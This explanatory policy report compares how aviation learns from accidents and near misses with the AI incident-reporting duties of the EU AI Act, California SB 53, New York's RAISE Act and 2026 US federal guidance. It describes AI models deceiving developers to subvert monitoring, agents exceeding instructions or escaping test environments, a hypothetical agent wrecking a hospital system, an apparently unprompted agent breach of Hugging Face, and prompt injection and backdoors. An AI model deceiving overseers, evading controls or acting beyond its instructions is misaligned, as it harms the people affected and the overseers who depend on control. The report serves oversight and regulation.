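# Frontier AI incident reporting duties and aviation's learning loop

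## How aviation learns from accidents and close calls

Commercial aviation has established routines for learning from its failures. People who see something go wrong report it, investigators work out why it happened, and regulators and airlines then change equipment, procedures or training. Flying has become far safer over the decades as these routines developed. Lawmakers now want something similar from artificial intelligence (AI) developers. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require, or will soon require, developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to public authorities. How much these requirements can achieve depends partly on why reporting worked in aviation and how much of aviation's safety record comes from it.

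A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on a very broad body of data so that people can use it for many different tasks, such as writing, programming and answering questions. The models behind chatbots like ChatGPT are familiar examples. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current models can do, and training one usually takes an enormous amount of computing power. The AI laws differ on which models count as frontier models. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as browsing the web or running code. It may take hundreds of steps without a person approving each one, so its operator may learn of a mistake only afterwards.

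### Accidents, incidents and near misses

Aviation law defines an accident by the harm it causes. *§ 830.2 Definitions*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), defines an accident as an event that occurs between when anyone boards an aircraft intending to fly and when everyone has got off, and in which a person dies or is seriously injured or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, uses similar wording.

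An aircraft can therefore have an accident without hitting anything. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), a yearly count by a non-profit safety body, includes two accidents in which a manoeuvre prompted by a collision-avoidance alert seriously injured cabin crew members. A flight that clears a mountain by a few hundred feet and lands normally does not count as an accident.

That crew has had an incident. *§ 830.2 Definitions*, as the rule stood in 2006, defines an incident as an occurrence other than an accident in the operation of an aircraft that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". The words "could affect" bring in events that hurt nobody. European investigators also class the worst of these as "serious incidents". The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Definition of a serious incident* applies that label where the circumstances point to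 a high probability of an accident. Its examples include two aircraft unintentionally converging and an aircraft almost flying into the ground under its pilots' control. The EU's AI Act uses "serious incident" differently, for an event that has already led to harm.

A near miss, or close call, is an event that could easily have caused harm but caused none, or less than it could have. The legal term in aviation is "incident", or "serious incident" for a bad one.

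### The five links of the learning loop

The learning loop is the cycle in which people notice and report an event, investigate it, analyse it alongside other events, fix the problems it exposed, and check whether the fixes worked. No single body does all of this. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules and runs air traffic control, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can only recommend changes. In Europe, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), each member state has an authority with a duty to investigate, and the EU's regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), takes part in the investigations.

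| Link | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and report | Crews, controllers, mechanics and airlines, to the NTSB, the FAA or a confidential channel at NASA | Staff and airlines, to national aviation authorities or EASA, with accidents going to the investigation authority |
| Investigate | NTSB | National safety investigation authorities |
| Analyse | NTSB, FAA, NASA and the airlines | National authorities, EASA and the airlines |
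| Fix | FAA, airlines and manufacturers | EU lawmakers, EASA, national authorities, airlines and manufacturers |
| Check | FAA inspectors; the NTSB follows up its own recommendations | EASA and national authorities; investigators record replies to their recommendations |

Aviation's learning loop works less well than its reputation suggests. Flight Safety Foundation calls for the industry to "restore and reinforce the global learning cycle". By its figures, authorities have released final reports on about 58 percent of the airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, but on only about 41 percent of the fatal ones. Fatal accidents may take longer to investigate, which would explain part of the gap. Still, for most of the fatal accidents, other airlines have no final report to learn from.

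### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 flying from Indianapolis to Washington with a stop in Columbus hit the western slope of Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles short of Dulles Airport. All 92 people on board died, including 85 passengers and seven crew members.

NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) describes the sequence of events. Strong crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National, so the crew diverted to Dulles. At 11:04, when the aircraft was level at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles from the airport, the controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean that he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet. That altitude was safe only after Round Hill, a point on the route closer to the airport, because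 the hills before it rose to almost 1,800 feet.

The chart in the cockpit gave 3,400 feet as the minimum altitude on the leg from Front Royal to Round Hill. The captain noticed the number and discussed it with his crew, but decided that it did not apply because he was not on that leg. The side-view drawing of the approach on the same chart left out Round Hill, and the NTSB thought the crew had probably paid most attention to that drawing. The controller considered the flight to be navigating for itself and therefore responsible for staying clear of the ground, while the crew thought the controller was doing that. An altitude warning sounded seven seconds before impact, too late to help.

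About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline, which the NTSB did not name, had made the same mistake in the same place. They descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out, before reaching Round Hill, and landed without trouble. They realised the mistake only when they reviewed the approach afterwards.

This near miss is instructive because it got partway through the learning loop. The crew noticed their error and reported it through an anonymous programme their airline had set up in January 1974, with a promise not to punish pilots for anything they reported. Without that programme, nobody beyond the crew might have learned of the error.

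The airline then investigated. A representative contacted the FAA at the Dulles tower and left with the understanding that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch the flights on radar when other duties allowed. The airline also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly. It concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA, but it sent its crews a notice reminding them that the words "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own and that they should review the other minimum altitudes before starting down.

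Somebody at the Dulles tower heard about the warning, so the usual account, that it never left the airline, is slightly wrong. But other airlines did not hear about it, as Connell, writing as a NASA researcher, stresses in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. She called what followed "an accident waiting to happen".

The analysis link was missing altogether, because nobody had the job of comparing reports of the same problem. The US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend, and the NTSB concluded that the FAA had known of the problem for several years. One crew's misreading of a chart looks like an isolated mistake until it is compared with those warnings, which suggest a fault in the phrase.

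Nobody checked the fix either. On 1 December a Dulles controller cleared Flight 514 for the approach from 44 miles out, well beyond the 30 miles that the other airline's representative had understood to be the limit. About half an hour before the crash, yet another crew had received a similar clearance. Its captain asked for the minimum altitude at his position, and the controller told him and offered a radar-guided approach, which he accepted. The same question would have given Flight 514's crew the information they needed to avoid the crash.

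### After the crash

The crash prompted a far more thorough response than the near miss had. The NTSB learned of it within 15 minutes and sent a team. It examined the cockpit voice recorder and the flight data recorder, held a public hearing, and adopted its report on 26 November 1975, just under a year after the crash. By then it had made 14 recommendations to the FAA.

By then the FAA had already made many changes. It had given airlines until December 1975 to install ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft gets too close to terrain. Controllers now had to include altitude restrictions in this kind of clearance, and the FAA was modifying its radar system to alert them when an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. It had also revised the rules on what pilots must do after receiving such a clearance.

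The investigators disagreed about the cause. The majority of three named the crew's decision to descend, which they traced to unclear air traffic control procedures and a misunderstanding between pilot and controller. The two dissenting members said there had been no difficulty over terminology. In their view, the handbook already required an altitude restriction and the controller had failed to give one, while the pilot had ignored a minimum on his chart or failed to ask. The central question was whether Flight 514 was a "radar arrival", a term the handbook did not define. The disagreement also affected the remedy, because the FAA would have to rewrite unclear procedures for everybody, whereas more training might be enough if two people had failed to follow clear ones.

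Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. Bobbie Allen, the head of accident investigation at the Civil Aeronautics Board, had made the same complaint in a 1966 speech, but it led to little change.

The FAA, which can take away a pilot's licence, opened its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, the US association of private pilots and aircraft owners, the agency recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, so it asked NASA to act as a third party. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA pays for and NASA runs, began work on 15 April 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and the FAA waives certain penalties for people who report in time.

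*NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary, records 1,464 reports in the system's first three months. From these, the staff produced 130 alert bulletins about possible hazards, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of them. Fifty years on, NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 alerts.

ASRS is strong at getting people to report and at analysing what they send, but its founders did not intend it to cover the whole loop. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that NASA does not verify the reports but passes information to authorities who can investigate. ASRS also leaves corrective action to others and does not demand or monitor it because, according to Connell, any appearance of taking sides could make people less willing to report.

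ASRS might have prevented the crash of Flight 514 had it existed in October 1974. An analyst could have seen the report, recognised the hazard and alerted the FAA and the airlines six weeks before the crash. The airlines could then have warned their crews without waiting for anyone. But the FAA had held similar warnings from TWA and the Air Force for years, and it is far from clear that one more would have prompted it to act. ASRS was a remedy for the shortage of reports, but the crash also exposed a regulator that did not act on the reports it had.

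### The other channels

Other channels run alongside ASRS. According to the software company Aviatize's summary of the rule, US aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain listed serious incidents. Under Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP), which began at American Airlines in 1994, employees report their own errors to a small committee from the company, the FAA and usually the union, in return for protection from most penalties. Many airlines routinely download data from ordinary flights and search it for warning signs that no crew thought worth reporting, such as approaches flown too fast or too steep.

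### The safety record and its causes

Flying has become much safer since the 1970s. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torres estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 per passenger boarding in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, roughly a 39-fold improvement. In the United States, the rate of fatal airline accidents fell from one in nearly 2 million departures in 1997 to one in about 4.5 million a decade later.

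Accident figures vary a lot from year to year. Flight Safety Foundation counted 101 airliner accidents in 2025, 12 of them fatal, compared with yearly averages of 110.2 and 11.8 over the previous five years. But 420 passengers and crew died, compared with an average of 173. The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad caused 241 of those deaths. These counts are also not adjusted for the number of flights.

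Some of the long fall is surely due to aviation's habit of reporting and learning. In an anniversary newsletter about its own programme, NASA says ASRS had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential talk during critical phases of flight. It also says ASRS was key to the development of crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and speak up. But NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

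Other things improved at the same time. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, who directed ASRS, gave full credit to vastly better aircraft, avionics, air traffic control equipment and ground facilities, and held that as hazards from hardware shrank, human error stood out more clearly as a cause of accidents. Timing also counts against giving the reporting system too much credit. By 1968, eight years before ASRS opened, the world's airlines already had the best safety record in their history. When the European Union rewrote its rules on reporting occurrences in 2014, it noted that the rate of fatal accidents had stayed fairly constant over the previous decade, for most of which an older directive had already required reporting. Lawmakers gave as a reason to do more that, with traffic growing, a constant rate meant more crashes in the end.

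The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs ASAP programmes for business aviation, judged its own reports good for showing where risk is concentrated but not yet refined enough to quantify how much the risk had changed (ACSF, 2026). If ACSF cannot measure that change within one part of aviation over a few years, nobody should expect a reliable percentage for all of aviation over fifty years.

Reporting and better equipment are also not really separate causes. Within about a year of Flight 514, the FAA required a new cockpit alarm, changed what controllers say, upgraded its radar and started a reporting programme. If fewer airliners then flew into mountains, the alarm was probably a large part of the reason, but the NTSB's investigation helped to show why aircraft needed one. The most defensible reading is that technology, training and air traffic control did much of the direct work of preventing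 crashes, while reports and investigations helped to decide which improvements came first and made them harder to put off. We can only guess how much more slowly crashes would have declined without those reports and investigations.

Reports do not always have that effect. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington National, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Flight Safety Foundation listed a "failure to convert warning signals into timely mitigations" among the weaknesses behind the collision.

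## What the EU, California and New York require AI developers to report

The AI laws focus on the first step of the learning loop, noticing and reporting incidents. The EU, California and New York laws cover different companies and events and set different deadlines, but all of them require much more of the company than of the authority that receives its report.

### The European Union's two duties

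The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Article 73 applies to companies that put "high-risk" AI systems on the European market, meaning systems for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid. A model is the trained program itself, and a system is a product built around one, such as a chatbot. A company that makes both can owe reports under both articles.

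Both duties rely on Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power or water supply
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
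- serious harm to property or the environment

One of these outcomes must actually have happened. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice has not caused a serious incident if the patient ignores the advice, but it probably has if the patient follows it and ends up in hospital, because the definition includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider of such a model must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under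 the EU AI Act*). The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

Article 55 does not set a deadline in days or list what an incident report must contain. Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out both (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55, but they can show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

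A signatory's deadline for its first report depends on what its model led to:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

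Each period starts when the company learns, or suspects with "reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved. A developer may not hear about an injury to a customer of one of its customers, so signatories commit to checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also commit to telling users and other companies how to report incidents to the developer or the authorities.

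The five-day category does not fit neatly with the Act. Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. The Code's drafters clearly wanted companies to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody gets hurt, since they named such theft as an example. But a company could argue that a theft of this kind is not a serious incident, unless the theft itself counts as serious harm to property.

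The first report covers seven points:

- the dates of the incident
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material available on the model's role
- the company's response
- anything the company recommends that the authorities do

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolution. By then it must also have supplied a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must keep its records for at least five years.

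The company carries out the root cause analysis itself. It also has much control over when the 60 days begin, because the Code treats an incident as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the risk. A slow company could send four-weekly updates for a long time before it had to submit a final report. Those updates must include missing information as it becomes available, so the AI Office should at least be able to see when the root cause is still missing.

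The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, which is close to aviation's definition. A company must include data on near misses only when it reports a serious incident and can reasonably connect them to it. Under a similar rule, the airline crew that descended too early towards Dulles in October 1974 and landed safely would have had nothing to report. The authorities would have learned of the mistake only as background to a later crash. The Code does require a company to review its safety framework after a near miss that shows a systemic risk has materialised.

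On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a reporting form that follows Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Article 55 does not oblige the AI Office to answer a report, investigate it or warn other developers. The Code cannot impose these duties on the Office, because the promises in it are made by companies.

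The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, gain access to models, order a recall and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so for now the Commission's powers mainly affect newer models.

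### High-risk systems

The European Union's *Article 73* (2024) sets a more detailed duty for high-risk systems. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products, in the member state where the incident occurred. It must do so immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

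Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate the incident. The provider must not alter the system, before telling the authorities, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Article 55 and California's law set no such deadline for the recipient of a report.

The start date of this duty is hard to determine. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and the European Commission gave August 2026 as the start when it published its draft guidance on the article. But in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule.

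The postponement covers the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, but the clause that sets the new dates does not mention Article 73. Read literally, Article 73 has applied since August 2026, although no systems yet count as high-risk. The sensible reading is that reports become due when the classification rules start to apply, which is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law. The Commission must write separate rules for machinery. These must reflect Article 73 and should also apply by 2 August 2028.

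Many older systems may never come under the reporting duty. The European Union exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their makers significantly change the design. New units of the same type and model are also exempt. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore screen applicants for years without its maker having to report any incidents. Aviation has no such exemption, so an accident to a thirty-year-old aircraft must be reported just like an accident to a new one. This difference matters because people may learn more from an old design in wide use than from a new one that few have tried.

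The Omnibus also changed where some reports go. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model now reports incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the national authority where the company is based. The same applies to AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include critical infrastructure, policing, border control and much of finance, where national bodies still receive the reports. A company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model also still reports to the national authority. The AI Office will therefore receive most reports about the big AI developers' models and their own products, which should make it easier to spot the same fault in both.

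Penalties follow the same division. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus allows fines for breaking any applicable provision, which clearly includes the duty to report. These fines are again capped at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office can also impose daily payments to force a company to answer its questions or submit to an inspection. For other systems, member states set the penalties for not reporting, which could vary by country.

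The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The draft presents reporting as a way to get problems corrected promptly and build public trust. It is also meant to match the OECD's incident reporting framework. It does not cover Article 55. According to act legal, the Commission holds that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm is not sure this will hold in practice.

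### California

California's governor signed *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53; State of California, 2025) in September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The total includes the computing used for later fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Some duties, and all the penalties, apply only to large developers.

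A frontier developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

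The definition of deception excludes evaluations that the developer designed to elicit it.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

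The first three kinds of incident require that someone has been harmed. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they lead to bodily injury, so a model that escapes its operator's control and destroys a company's data would not qualify under either heading. Deception is the only kind that a developer must report before any harm has happened, and the developer must first conclude that its model deceived it and that the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe.

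California's triggers are therefore much narrower than the EU's in most respects. If a patient follows a chatbot's bad advice and ends up in hospital, that could be a serious incident under the EU definition. In California, the same injury would qualify only if the developer had lost control of the model (SB 53 does not define loss of control) or if the injury were part of a catastrophe. But California also covers a model that deceives its developer without injuring anyone, which has no equivalent in the EU definition.

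The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident puts anyone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A developer could comply fully by sending one paragraph on day 15. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but it does not have to do so, find a root cause, or file a final report. The Legislature probably wanted to keep the burden low, but an analyst comparing several one-paragraph reports would struggle to learn why the incidents happened.

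Members of the public can report incidents too. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It may forward reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 does not require it to investigate or to warn other developers. From 1 January 2027, it must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

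Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. These summaries could cover much that incident reports miss, because companies may use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. But they rely on the company's own assessment, so they will leave out any problem the company has overlooked.

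Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 53, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to. For a company above that threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while EU fines can reach 3 percent. The fine alone is unlikely to persuade a company to report an embarrassing incident, though the risk of a court case over concealing one might be a better deterrent.

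### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it to bring it closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act aligned some key definitions with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The encyclopaedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law. As in California, a report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement and whether the incident involved internal use, according to IRMI, a publisher for insurance professionals. Members of the public can send reports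 in both states.

The biggest difference is New York's 72-hour deadline, which is a fifth of the time California allows and falls to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, written about the Act as Hochul first signed it, describes the period as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. On that reading, the deadline is less strict than it looks, because a company could spend two weeks deciding whether its model had deceived it and still report on time, provided it did so within three days of deciding.

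In New York, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. According to Fisher Phillips, the office will register developers, charge them fees to fund its oversight, issue regulations and publish annual reports. New York will therefore have a body whose main job is supervising these companies and which can write more detailed rules as it learns. California has no such body, and its Office of Emergency Services handles AI incidents alongside its other work.

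The new office and the attorney general share enforcement of the Act against large developers, and private individuals cannot sue under it. When Hochul first signed the Act, eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Hochul called the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", while Wiley called it "another unique state standard". Both are partly right, because a developer could send the same short report to both states but would have to meet New York's deadline.

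Suppose an AI agent exceeds its instructions, breaks into a hospital's network and wrecks the system that monitors intensive care, and a patient dies. All three regimes apply to the developer, which has signed the EU's Code and confirms on 1 March 2027 that its model caused the incident. If other patients are in imminent danger, the developer must alert authorities in California and New York by 2 March. It must report to the EU's AI Office by 3 March if the disruption is irreversible, and by 6 March in any case because this was a cyberattack. New York's report is due by 4 March. California's is due by 16 March, when the developer will already have written most of what that report needs.

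### What could change

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider thresholds in federal and international rules, and whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply to it. The recommendations go to the Legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them.

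That review covers which companies must report but not the definition of a critical safety incident, so SB 53 does not require anyone to review regularly whether the four kinds of incident are the right ones. Experience with actual reports will probably help answer that question more than it will help set the computing threshold. The department could still comment on the definition, and legislators could consider it themselves.

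A federal reporting scheme could replace much of the state one. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that opts in then follows the federal standard, and failing to meet it violates California law. Federal guidance does not ordinarily bind companies, so designating it would give it legal force for developers that opt in. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state could receive fewer reports to analyse. New York's office will also be able to approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk.

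Federal law could also override the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. The contract exception could become important because AI developers increasingly work for the federal government.

### The objection from industry

Industry opponents of these laws argue that companies must spend money on staff and legal advice to address catastrophic risks that are still hypothetical. The text of SB 53 gives them some support, since its findings refer to "concern that" advanced AI "could have" capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. EU lawmakers have conceded part of the point about cost, acknowledging in the Omnibus that delays to standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

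The objection is weak against the duty to report incidents. Most of the triggers require a death, an injury or some other serious harm, so a company whose models cause none will rarely have anything to report. When it does, California and New York require four short items. The EU's Code calls for considerably more, including regular monitoring for incidents elsewhere, but most of its paperwork also starts only after something has gone wrong.

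The industry's complaint has more force against the duties that apply all the time, such as the quarterly summaries, and against the rule on deceptive models, which requires a report before anyone is hurt. Whether those duties are worthwhile depends on how much one expects to learn from events that did no damage. Aviation's experience suggests that such events can teach quite a lot. The danger that the crew near Dulles reported in October 1974 stayed hypothetical until Flight 514 crashed. A stronger version of the complaint would be that AI companies do not yet know which harmless events are worth reporting, and that a vague duty could produce many reports that nobody can use.

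The table sets out the four duties side by side. The Code's terms apply only to companies that have signed it.

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident (four kinds) | Critical safety incident (the same four kinds) |
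| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
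| Content | Under the Code, seven points at first, then a root cause analysis | Initial report, which the provider may complete later | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, whether internal use | The same four points |
| Updates | Under the Code, every four weeks, with a final report within 60 days of resolution | Provider must investigate and complete its report | Optional | Depends partly on the new office's rules |
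| Recipient's duties | None specific to a report | Appropriate measures within seven days | Review reports; anonymised annual report from 2027 | Annual reports |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same where the AI Office supervises; otherwise set nationally | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, as reported in December 2025 |
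| Start | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | In practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

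## Which events count as reportable

Almost every trigger in the EU, California and New York laws depends on harm that has already happened. Lawmakers could instead require a report when an event reveals a danger, even if it hurt nobody. Aviation classes harmful events as accidents and dangerous events that caused no harm as incidents, so the early descent towards Dulles in October 1974 counted as an incident even though the crew landed normally.

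The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction for AI. Its online monitor labels an event an "AI incident" if harm has occurred and an "AI hazard" if harm is only plausible. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models because of concerns that hackers could misuse them. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classes one report of the episode as a hazard because nobody had yet reported direct harm.

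Under a harm-based duty, a regulator can usually establish whether somebody died or a hospital lost its network, and won't have many reports to read. A danger-based duty gives earlier warning, but it requires a judgment about what might have happened, and reasonable people will disagree about that. The only clearly danger-based trigger in the three laws is the clause on models that deceive their developers, which California and New York share. Reports under the EU's Code of Practice include near misses only as background to a serious incident.

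### The federal definitions of October 2026

US federal agencies have since defined a danger-based category but attached no duty to it. On 16 October 2026 three of them published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. They were the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), the electronic intelligence agency NSA (National Security Agency) and the cyber defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). The guidance uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI.

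Under the guidance, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed. These measures can be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to define the scope of the agents' task or to ensure human oversight. The incident can happen while a company is developing, evaluating or using an agent, and it counts even if it affects no one outside the company.

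An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The threshold is a step earlier than aviation's because it is based on loss of control rather than harm. If an agent breaks into another company's server and damages nothing, that is a near miss in aviation's terms but already a full control incident under the federal guidance. A near miss under the guidance would be something like an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails only because a network filter happens to block it.

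The guidance counts an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. It therefore treats an agent's actions as instructed if they result from a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page. The same applies to a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. Such attacks do not count as the primary cause of a control incident, but they may well be cybersecurity incidents. The guidance distinguishes the two types by whether the AI system is the source of the trouble or the target. An agent that breaks into somebody else's computers without instructions can cause both at once.

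The exclusion makes sense for engineers, because stopping an attacker and correcting a model that misbehaves unprompted are different jobs. It works less well for deciding what to report, since a company may not know the cause when the report is due. When the AI company Hugging Face announced a breach of its systems in July, it wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. The company did not know that the agents belonged to OpenAI, or that nobody had told them to attack it. A reporting rule based on the federal definition would need a default for events whose cause is still unknown, and the safest default would be to report them.

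The guidance also does not define "significant". It tells companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and lists severity scoring as an area for future work.

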